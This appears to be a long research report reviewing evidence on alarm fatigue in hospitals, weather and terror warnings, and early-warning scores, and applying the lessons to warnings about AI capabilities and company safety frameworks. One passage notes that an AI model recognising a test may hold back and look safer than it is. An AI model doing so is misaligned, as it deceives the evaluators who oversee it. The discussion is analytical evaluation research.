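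Bonafide and colleagues came closer to isolating fatigue in 2015. They filmed 210 hours of care at a children's hospital, during which 5,070 alarms sounded, and counted how many non-actionable alarms each nurse had heard in the previous two hours. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these alarms, both in intensive care (where 13% of alarms were actionable) and on an ordinary ward (where 1% were). Workload could still explain this, since a busy two hours can bring both more alarms and less time to answer them.

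The same group then ran a larger study with 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that nearly all of the 11,745 alarms were valid but only 50 were critical. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary by the US healthcare quality agency AHRQ, gives the average response time as more than ten minutes, while the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* gives it as seven. Yet nurses responded to the critical alarms in about a minute. They were slowest late in their shifts and fastest for lethal heart rhythms. They also responded faster if they had less than a year's experience, were caring for only one patient, or had already answered an alarm from the same child.

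When Bonafide and colleagues collected more data, recent exposure to non-actionable alarms did not predict how long nurses took to respond, so the best evidence of short-term alarm fatigue did not hold up. They suggested that years of exposure might matter more than the last two hours. That would fit the quicker response of new nurses, though new nurses may also just be less sure of themselves.

The gap between one minute and seven or more is the most encouraging result in this literature. It suggests that the nurses, like the air traffic controllers, ignored alarms that were safe to ignore. They knew the patients and could often see the readings for themselves. But there were only 50 critical alarms, and an average of one minute could include a few dangerous delays.

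*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) tested the same relationship on far more data, almost 400,000 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. The median time until someone confirmed an alarm on the monitor was 11 seconds for severe alarms and 132 seconds for milder ones. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to slow the response to a severe alarm by one second, but only about five to slow the response to a milder one by the same amount. The two larger departments averaged roughly 120 alarms an hour. If that number doubled and the relationship held, staff would take about one second longer to confirm a severe alarm and about 25 seconds longer for a milder one. Staff apparently protected their response to severe alarms by letting the others wait. The study could not link alarms to individual nurses, though, so it might have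 missed a few who had stopped responding.

A low response rate can also have an innocent explanation. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) used cameras in the private rooms of ten newborns in intensive care. Over about 2,400 hours, the monitors raised 5,967 critical alarms. A nurse was already in the room for about a third of them, and one came within 90 seconds for only 26% of the rest.

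That is less worrying than it sounds, because most alarms ended before anyone could have walked down the corridor. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds and the median slow-heart alarm lasted six. Nurses received every critical alarm on a handheld device and could wait to see whether it continued. Each additional 20 seconds raised the odds of a visit by 15%. Nurses were also quicker to visit babies whose condition was unstable. Joshi and colleagues didn't compare busy periods with quiet ones, so their study shows how nurses choose among alarms but not whether a long run of alarms wears them down. Brief alarms are common elsewhere too. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026).

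### What nurses say about alarms

Survey findings are much more negative. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven studies of 389 intensive care nurses, all based on questionnaires or interviews. Nurses in several countries agreed that nuisance alarms are too frequent, interrupt care and reduce trust in the monitors. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 articles and also reported headaches, exhaustion, anxiety and burnout. It included studies regardless of quality, which is normal for a review meant to chart a field but makes it a poor guide to the size of any effect.

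One figure shows how such evidence can become overstated as papers cite one another. Lewandowska and colleagues write that 93% of nurses in one survey said alarm fatigue *may* cause staff to silence or ignore alarms. Bråberg and colleagues cite that review for the claim that 93% of nurses reported that it *had* done so. A reader of both reviews might count them as independent confirmation.

Survey answers can also be hard to reconcile. Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, questioned all 39 nurses in a heart and transplant unit. Thirty-eight agreed that nuisance alarms disrupt care and lead staff to switch alarms off inappropriately, yet 19 of the 39 also agreed that nearly all alarms require a nurse to act. In the Dutch newborn unit, most nurses told Joshi and colleagues that they found critical alarms clinically relevant and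 did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle, but only 23% said they would go to the room immediately.

It is also unclear whether reported fatigue increases with exposure. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses in Germany, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) reports that evidence for the size of the link between alarm load and fatigue is lacking, and that researchers don't agree on how to measure fatigue.

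The surveys are still useful evidence that constant alarms make the job miserable. Staff in the Swedish emergency departments described "the boy who cried wolf" in interviews, but the timing data showed hardly any delay for severe alarms. Both could be true if people can feel worn out long before they respond worse to the most serious alarms. In that case, an organisation that waits for measured delays may notice the problem late, and one that relies on complaints may wrongly conclude that its staff have stopped responding.

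### What happened when hospitals cut the number of alarms

If too many alarms cause the trouble, removing some should help, and hospitals have tried several ways to do it. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) returns to the heart and transplant unit, where the staff adjusted limits, switched off alarms that overlapped with others, and retrained the nurses. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) evaluates software that prompts a nurse to adjust a patient's limits after repeated alarms. Some of its authors worked for Philips, which makes the software. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) covers 100 hours of observing nurses in an Iranian intensive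 care unit before a training course and 100 hours after it. The table also includes two older studies from the review by Paine and colleagues.

| Change | Alarms | Response or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lower oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90%, in a randomised trial (Paine and colleagues) | 61% fewer | 6% of patients had low oxygen for over a minute, against 2% |
| Wider limits and delays, with every patient on a monitor (Paine and colleagues) | 4 per patient per day afterwards | Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |
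| Overlapping alarms off, limits adjusted, nurses retrained (Sowan and colleagues) | 33% fewer per patient per day | Nurses' attitudes hardly changed |
| Software prompts to adjust limits (Ruppel and colleagues) | 4.7% fewer of the targeted types | Fewer nurses reported that someone had ignored an important alarm |
| Training in alarm management (Yousefinya and colleagues) | 54% fewer false alarms | Nurses responded to 62% of alarms, up from 43% |

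The randomised trial is the best designed of these studies, and its result is the least reassuring. The lower limit made the recovery room much quieter for staff, but three times as many patients had low oxygen for more than a minute. Lowering the limit had reduced false alarms but increased misses, as detection theory predicts. A unit that reported only its alarm count would have called this a success. In the trial's analysis, a 15-second delay would have removed a similar number of alarms, but warnings would have come later when oxygen fell suddenly and severely.

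Removing duplicate alarms looks safer. In the heart and transplant unit, nearly four fifths of the overall fall in alarms came from switching off five alarms for patterns of extra heartbeats. The staff kept a sixth alarm, for the total number of extra heartbeats per minute, and made it more sensitive by lowering its limit from ten to six. That alarm then sounded more often, rising from 4.4 to 6.4 times per patient per day, while the other five fell from about 23 to almost none. The project did not measure missed events or response times, so it did not show that the change was safe, though that is plausible.

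Yet the nurses there were about as annoyed as before. They still faced 59 alarms per patient per day, and half of them wanted more training on the monitors. In the software study, alarms fell much less, but the nurses' survey answers improved. Neither study had a control group, so the reason for the difference is hard to determine. Nurses may care more about feeling in control of the number of alarms than about the number itself, or they may have liked the new software.

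Only the Iranian study among these before-and-after projects measured how people responded. Before the course, about 20% of alarms were true and nurses responded to 43% of all alarms. Afterwards, about half were true and nurses responded to 62%. This fits the idea that people respond more when alarms are more reliable, though the response rate rose much less than the share of true alarms and was above it both times. If nurses had strictly matched their response rate to that share, as Bliss, Gilson and Deaton saw, it would have risen from 20% to about 50%. The course had also just told the nurses that alarms matter, and observers were in the room. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, with 33 breathing-rate alarms after the course in one place and 69 in another.

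Later evidence has not settled the question. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine recent studies and found that most programmes reduced non-actionable alarms, by up to 43% in one case. In another, the total number of alarms rose after nurses tailored the limits to each patient. Hardly any of the studies measured patient outcomes.

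### Tornadoes and hurricanes

People are told to shelter during a tornado warning, usually for less than an hour, and about three quarters of US warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared places with higher and lower shares of false alarms, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and allowing for differences such as storm strength. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

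Simmons and Sutter's study is the strongest evidence for a harmful cry-wolf effect, because it counts deaths instead of asking people what they would do. Its weakness is that false alarms weren't randomly assigned. Places with many false alarms may differ in housing, sirens or the kind of storms they get, and a regression can adjust only for recorded differences. The study also estimated that longer advance notice and fewer false alarms saved lives to about the same extent. Forecasters therefore couldn't expect to save lives by raising or lowering their warning threshold, and would need better forecasts to do so.

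Researchers have tested whether people in places with more false alarms notice them and respond less to tornado warnings, and the results are mixed. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, consistent with Simmons and Sutter's result. But the false alarm rate people perceived was not clearly related to the actual rate, and people disagreed about what counts as a false alarm. In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues found, by contrast, that people's impressions of warning accuracy partly reflected the local record. People who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less inclined to act on a hypothetical warning.

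*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. Oddly, those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely both notice the false alarms and heed the warnings.

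Part of the confusion may come from the definition of a false alarm. Until 2007 the Weather Service issued tornado warnings for whole counties. If a tornado touched down in one corner of a county, the warning was officially correct, but most of the people who had gone to their basements saw no tornado. Residents would probably then count as false alarms some warnings that were correct in the official statistics.

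In 1996, officials told people on the South Carolina coast to evacuate ahead of Hurricane Bertha and, less than two months later, Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Dow and Cutter surveyed residents afterwards for *Crying Wolf* (1998) and found little sign that the first false alarm had discouraged them from leaving the second time, even though evacuating is far more disruptive than spending an hour in the basement. People had watched the forecasts and could see that the storm had been real and had turned. Sorensen's *Hazard Warning Systems* (2000), a review of 20 years of research, similarly concludes that false alarms do little damage when people understand why the danger did not arrive.

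### An alert that never went down

The Homeland Security Advisory System, which the United States used from March 2002 to April 2011, illustrates a different problem, in which a warning stays in place for years. The system had five coloured levels of terrorist threat, from green (low) to red (severe). The national level began at yellow, the middle of the scale, and officials raised it to orange several times but never lowered it to blue or green. The level for air travel stayed at orange from August 2006 until the system ended, so passengers heard announcements of the same "high" threat for more than four years.

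Even an accurate warning level, if it never changes, gives no information about how today differs from yesterday. Shapiro and Cohen argued in *Color Bind* (2007) that the system also failed because people were rarely told why the level had changed or what to do about it. Local governments did have to respond. In March 2003, with the level at orange and war in Iraq beginning, the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending an extra $70 million a week on security. Officials could raise the level on vague intelligence, but if they lowered it and an attack followed, they would be blamed.

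No one can say how much the colour-coded alerts dulled the public's response, because there was no comparison group and no attack to test it. The government's remedy was to replace them with alerts about particular threats, each with an expiry date, so officials now have to justify keeping an alert in force rather than justify ending it.

### Which findings apply to someone reading AI reports

The people who most need to recognise a capability jump are evaluators and officials, who read one report after another about new models rather than respond to audible alarms. Many of the delays in hospitals came from the length of a shift, the distance to a room, or two patients needing help at once, whereas an evaluator can reread a report that arrived at a bad moment. We therefore can't use the hospital response times, measured in seconds, to predict how these readers will behave. Workload could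 matter in a different way if reports arrive faster than a small team can check them.

People's tendency to respond less when alarms are less reliable should apply to AI warnings too, because it requires only that they have a belief about how often warnings are right. The tornado surveys suggest that this belief can be badly wrong. A nurse usually finds out within minutes whether an alarm mattered, but still has to judge the false alarm rate from experience rather than a count. Someone reading about AI may wait months to find out, or never find out, and may judge the rate from the tone of the news. Track records of the kind Grace recommends would give such a reader a better basis for judging it.

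How readers respond to a false alarm also depends on why they think it happened. Coastal residents could see why a hurricane missed them, because they could watch it turn away. When a company adds safeguards as a precaution and nothing happens, a reader may mistake the precaution for a failed prediction. Explaining afterwards why nothing happened seems as important as wording the original warning carefully, and far fewer people do it.

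The burden of responding also matters, though its effect is harder to separate from other influences. Sheltering from a tornado takes an hour, an evacuation takes days, and the orange alerts cost cities millions. With AI warnings, reading a report more closely takes little effort, repeating a test takes more, and delaying a model is a much greater burden. After a run of false alarms, people would probably keep taking the easy steps and start to resist the harder ones, so an evaluator's willingness to keep reading is weak evidence that anyone would still agree to a delay.

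Hospitals' experience with duplicates applies fairly directly to AI warnings. Grouping a company's announcement with the stories that repeat it would remove much of the volume without losing any evidence. Raising the threshold for which findings to read is riskier, as the oxygen trial showed.

The reassuring results are harder to apply to AI. Nurses and air traffic controllers could safely ignore most alarms because they had another way to see the same danger, from the patient's condition or on a radar screen, and because they had practice. The nurses in the larger Philadelphia study encountered a critical alarm about once in every 11 hours of video. Evaluators outside a company often see only the results it chooses to publish, and nobody has seen enough confirmed jumps in dangerous capability to learn what they look like. If evaluators start to ignore most warnings, there is much less reason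 to expect that they will ignore only the false ones.

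## Hospital deterioration scores: from many weak signs to one trigger

A patient who is getting worse on an ordinary hospital ward may not set off any alarm. Breathing gets a little faster, the pulse rises, blood pressure drops, and each change alone could be harmless. A deterioration score combines several such signs into one number, which triggers a clinical response when it reaches a set value. Researchers have checked these scores against what later happened to hundreds of thousands of patients. They have also run trials to find out whether using the scores saves lives, and some accurate scores made no measurable difference to patients.

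### How NEWS2 works

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, launched Britain's National Early Warning Score in 2012. Before then, British hospitals used many different scores, and staff could encounter a different one whenever they changed hospital or even ward. The college's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) introduced the current version, which NHS England has endorsed for adult patients. A nurse measures six signs and notes whether the patient needs extra oxygen. The college's *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) assigns each sign 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and adds 2 for extra oxygen.

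| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Blood oxygen (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
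| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The total ranges from 0 to 20. It determines who must respond and how soon staff must measure the patient again, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017).

| Score | Measure again | Response |
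|---|---|---|
| 0 | Within 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Within 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to call for help |
| 3 for any one sign | Within an hour | The patient's medical team reviews the case |
| 5–6 | Within an hour | Urgent assessment by someone trained in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuously | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

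Staff therefore collect the most data on the patients who worry them most. The college also tells staff to request an urgent review of any patient they are concerned about, whatever the score.

Until 2017, a score of 3 for any one sign counted as much as a total score of 5. An analysis of a large set of patient records found that responding to single extreme signs would add 40% to the workload and detect only 3% more adverse outcomes. Taken at face value, these figures mean that an extra alert was about a thirteenth as likely as an existing one to find a patient in trouble. The Royal College of Physicians kept the trigger, but its *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) now rates it as a lower risk than a total of 5.

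### One patient, six hours apart

Suppose a nurse checks a woman on the morning after an operation and again that afternoon.

| Sign | 8 a.m. | Points | 2 p.m. | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 14 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Blood oxygen, without extra oxygen | 98% | 0 | 95% | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 150 | 0 | 112 | 0 |
| Pulse | 68 | 0 | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
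| Temperature | 36.8 | 0 | 37.9 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | | 4 |

Her total of 4 is still in the low range, so a nurse has to assess her, but nobody has to call a doctor, and the next check could be six hours away. Yet her pulse has risen by half, and her blood pressure has fallen by 38, which earned no points because 112 is normal for most people. She may be bleeding or developing an infection. A man in the next bed with long-standing heart disease might score 4 every day for a week, and based on the total alone, he would get the same response. It was also lucky that the nurse came at 2 p.m., because after a score of 0 the next check wasn't due until 8 p.m.

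The college does recommend following each patient's scores over time, and NEWS2 adjusts for what is normal for the patient in one case. Some people with chronic lung disease normally have low blood oxygen, and on the ordinary scale a reading of 90% would score 3 points every time. NEWS2 has a separate scale for these patients, on which 88% to 92% scores 0.

A change in a patient's score is harder to measure than its level, because the difference between two equally noisy readings with independent errors is about 1.4 times as noisy as either reading. A rule based only on change would also miss a patient who arrived very ill and stayed that way. It makes sense to watch both the level and the change, as it does with AI models.

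### How many patients must staff check?

A cut-off has to suit both the accuracy of the score and the number of people available to respond. The number needed to evaluate is how many alerts staff must check to find one real case. It equals 1 divided by the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are real, so at 10% staff check ten alerts for each real case. Hospitals also care about the number of alerts per day and the lead time between an alert and the event.

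*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the same 362,926 stays at seven US hospital campuses. In 16,693 of these stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. The table compares the original NEWS with the machine learning model eCART and the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the most widely used hospital records software in the United States. Edelson and colleagues matched the other scores' cut-offs to NEWS totals of 5 and 7.

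| Score and cut-off | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught | Stays flagged per deterioration caught | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 | 32% | 84% | 8.2 | 31 hours |
| eCART, 94 | 20% | 84% | 5.3 | 22 hours |
| Epic index, 41 | 33% | 82% | 8.9 | 31 hours |
| NEWS, 7 | 14% | 67% | 4.6 | 8 hours |
| eCART, 97 | 13% | 76% | 3.7 | 11 hours |
| Epic index, 54 | 10% | 54% | 4.2 | 1 hour |

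Raising the NEWS cut-off from 5 to 7 would flag about 64,000 fewer stays but miss about 2,800 more deteriorations, or one for every 23 stays no longer flagged. It would also cut the median lead time from 31 hours to eight. Earlier research suggests that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of showing signs of deterioration, so eight hours may be enough, though one hour probably isn't. Edelson and colleagues counted a missed deterioration as zero hours of warning, which partly explains the Epic index's short lead time. More lead time isn't always better, since a doctor who comes 31 hours before a crisis may find nothing to treat.

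Researchers usually summarise accuracy with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. eCART reached 0.895, NEWS 0.829 and the Epic index 0.808. If the two groups' scores follow bell-shaped curves of equal width, those figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.8, 1.3 and 1.2. The good test in the detection theory examples had a d′ of 3.3, so hospitals are working with much weaker evidence.

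Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead to its machine learning method and its many extra inputs, especially trends. eCART gives heavy weight to the fastest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure in the previous 24 hours, which would have helped the woman in the example. Trend data probably also reduce false alarms from patients whose readings are abnormal but stable. At least one author is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART, but the study also found that NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, beat two commercial AI scores. Two earlier studies that defined deterioration differently ranked the Epic index above NEWS, so the order isn't settled.

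Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in northern California use a model that recalculates each patient's risk every hour. Escobar and colleagues (2020) report in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* that the model sends an alert when the chance of deterioration in the next 12 hours reaches 8%. This produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49% of deteriorations. Under the decision rule from detection theory, 8% is the right cut-off if a miss is about 11.5 times as bad as a needless check. Many people would think a miss is worse than that, which would justify a lower cut-off, but a hospital with 350 patients already gets about ten alerts a day at 8%, and each one takes up skilled staff.

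If a cut-off produces more alerts than the responders can handle, the ward staff have to choose which alerts to act on. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes a concern that alerts for NEWS2 totals of 5 or more would overwhelm on-call doctors. Some hospitals therefore let senior ward nurses decide that an alert needs no further action, for example because the patient already has a treatment plan. The nurses can also call for help with a patient who scores below 5.

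### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and it can kill quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model to predict it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, although few outsiders had tested it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, while flagging 18% of all patients.

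Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which accounts for part of the gap. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so a high score could simply reflect that suspicion. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the model produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

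Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and this time the results were in line with Epic's own figures. All four systems had tuned the new version, but Epic had also changed its method, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from tuning.

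A single cut-off would not have worked everywhere. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 on the model's 100-point scale and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have missed many more cases. The researchers' accuracy figures leave out the 30% of Michigan's cases that began in the first hour, before the blood count that the model needs was available. When those are included, Michigan's own cut-off would have caught only about 42% of its cases.

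The number needed to evaluate depended on the time allowed between an alert and sepsis. Staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within four hours, and 21 to 35 for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. If sepsis at any later point in the stay counted, the number fell to four to eight. A vendor could quote either end of that range for the same model. Warnings about AI that give no date have the same problem, because more of them will seem correct the longer people wait.

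The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture (a test for infection) and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, and so help create the case that makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived. But all four health systems had been using alerts from the old version, which could already have been raising the recorded rates.

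### Did patients do better?

An accurate alert helps only if someone can respond usefully. In the MERIT trial, researchers randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to carry on as before or to introduce emergency teams that ward staff could call to a deteriorating patient. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* reports that the hospitals introducing teams had four months to prepare and then ran the teams for six months. The teams made no significant difference to the main outcome, which combined cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions and unexpected deaths.

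*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* offers two explanations for MERIT's result: the trial had too few hospitals to detect a moderate benefit, and staff rarely called the teams. MERIT recorded 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions. The one hospital in the later study, which had spent a year preparing, recorded 48.7 per 1,000 surgical patients and saw fewer long-term deaths. The low call rate plausibly explains MERIT's result, but a before-and-after comparison at one hospital is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

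Automatic alerts don't rely on a nurse to decide that a patient meets the criteria, but they haven't reliably helped either. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* includes a randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues (2013) with 19,116 patients. The alerts were highly specific for patients who went on to intensive care or died, but sending the alerts to a nurse manager changed neither outcome. Escobar and colleagues describe a later randomised trial in which alerts went to a rapid response team, and patients went home sooner but no fewer died. At another hospital, ward nurses largely ignored an automated version of NEWS, and deaths didn't change.

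*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports a better result at a British hospital where a monitoring system sent abnormal readings straight to the response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and the team gave more fluids and antibiotics. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 25, and the study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital could explain it.

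Kaiser's programme is much larger and uses a two-stage alarm, with a person as the second test. Its designers worried about alarm fatigue, so ward staff never saw the scores. Instead, specially trained nurses in another location reviewed the records of every patient who reached the 8% cut-off and called a rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse, who had no patients of her own, assessed the patient and contacted the doctor. The remote nurses then checked that the hospital had followed the programme's standards.

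Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals one after another between 2016 and 2019, so the researchers could compare flagged patients at hospitals using it with patients elsewhere who would have been flagged. After adjusting for age, illness and other differences, they found that the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme. They estimated that it prevented about 520 deaths a year.

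Only the first three hospitals adopted the programme in random order. The researchers couldn't find changes in treatment that would explain the benefit, and they concede that a broader change in the hospitals' culture might have caused it. The death rate among patients who never reached the cut-off hardly changed, which is evidence against a general improvement in care, but not against staff paying more attention to the sickest patients. Changes in treatment were clearer with an earlier version of eCART. After hospitals introduced it, deaths among high-risk patients fell, and Edelson and colleagues note that staff also rechecked vital signs more often and moved patients to intensive care sooner.

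The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a score called CONCERN. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check on them more often, sometimes well before the vital signs look alarming. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that a model uses the timing and frequency of these checks to calculate an hourly risk score for the whole care team. In a year-long trial, researchers randomly assigned 74 units in two health systems to use the score or not. Of about 60,000 patients, 0.55% died in hospital in units with the score and 0.95% in units without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports a 35.6% lower risk of death and 11.2% shorter stays.

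This is a very large effect for a score that only informs people, particularly after the earlier trials found so little. The team that developed CONCERN also ran the trial, so it would be good for another group to repeat it. An earlier warning is of little use if there is no bed, and Liu, a clinician who reviewed the trial, recommended that hospitals add intensive care capacity before adopting such a score.

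### Why did some programmes help?

None of these trials compared the same score with and without a dedicated responder, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Bailey's accurate alerts went to a manager and brought no benefit, while Kaiser's went to people whose job was to act on them. Kaiser's score missed half of all deteriorations, so its success can't be due to great accuracy. CONCERN complicates the idea that a dedicated responder makes the difference, because it informed the whole care team instead of a special nurse. Perhaps the staff trusted it more because it was based on their colleagues' worries.

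A required action at each level also makes it possible to learn from failure. While designing NEWS, the college noted that if hospitals respond to the same score in different ways, nobody can tell whether a bad result is due to the score or to the response. MERIT's result, for example, might mean that emergency teams don't work, or only that staff didn't call them.

Outside testing and retuning are useful mainly because they keep the alerts worth answering. The Michigan study showed that the first Epic model, which hospitals were relying on, missed two thirds of cases, though it could not show that the model had harmed patients. The models need repeated retuning because patients and treatments change, and doctors change their behaviour in response to the alerts.

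### Where the comparison with AI fails

Kaiser built its model from 649,418 hospital stays, 19,153 of which ended in a deterioration. AI evaluators have no comparable record of which models turned out to be dangerous. Even if they had five confirmed capability jumps and their test had caught all five, there would still be a lot of doubt about the test, because one that catches only 55% of jumps would catch five out of five about 5% of the time. With hardly any confirmed cases, evaluators can't calculate a positive predictive value or work out whether an unusual result on a hacking test should add one point or three to a model's score.

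NEWS also began with expert judgement. A committee chose the signs and set the points after looking at existing scores and hospital data. Its members could then test the result on 198,755 sets of observations and compare it with 33 other scores. A committee could write a similar chart for AI in a few weeks, and it might be sensible, but nobody could check it in the same way.

AI models also change much faster than patients do. A resting pulse of 70 is normal in every generation, but a typical score on an AI benchmark can be out of date within months, and the next model may have abilities that no earlier model had. Hospitals can retune a score on last year's patients because this year's are similar, whereas an AI evaluator who retuned a test on last year's models would be fitting it to models that are already obsolete.

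Patients can't hide a fast pulse from a nurse, and although some people's blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it, that error makes them look sicker than they are. An AI model that recognises a test, however, may behave differently than it does in use, and if it holds back, it will look safer than it is. Adding up the results of several tests doesn't solve this, because a model that recognises one may recognise the others.

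A miss could also do more harm with AI than in a hospital. Each deterioration that Kaiser's score misses affects one patient, and ward staff may still notice it. If evaluators miss a dangerous capability, thousands of people could be using the model before anyone finds out. A single extreme result also deserves more weight with AI than it has in NEWS2. One abnormal vital sign usually has a harmless explanation, but one ability, such as designing a pathogen, could be enough to cause a disaster even if the model were otherwise ordinary.

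AI developers can more easily borrow the parts of the hospital system that don't depend on thousands of past cases. A developer can decide in advance who must respond to a result and how quickly, and can test more often as a model approaches a threshold. Outsiders can repeat the developer's tests with their own definition of success, as the Michigan researchers did.

Evaluators could also collect a substitute for the missing cases. Hospitals count transfers to intensive care partly because deaths are too rare to study on their own. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be cases where someone later finds that a model could do something its original tests suggested it could not, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo and hacking. If developers recorded every such case, with the date and the size of the gap between the original and later results, evaluators could roughly estimate how often their tests miss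 an ability, though only for abilities that somebody eventually found.

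## The thresholds AI companies have written, and how they are triggered

The closest thing AI developers have to the NEWS2 chart is a safety framework, in which a company lists the capabilities that worry it and what it will do if a model reaches them. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies' thresholds depend much more on judgement than NEWS2 does, where two nurses who score the same patient should get the same number. Since 2025, companies have often added safeguards without deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

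### Ability, expected harm and rate of progress

Some thresholds describe an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer system. Others describe the damage people would probably do with the model, and still others describe how fast AI is improving.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Ability: help people with basic training make known weapons, or stand in for the few experts who could make new ones | Ability: help novices make known weapons (High), or help experts make new ones (Critical) | Expected harm: give attackers enough help to add severe harm |
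| Cyber | None | Ability: attack reasonably hardened targets automatically (High), or many hardened critical systems with no human help (Critical) | Expected harm: give attackers enough help to add severe harm |
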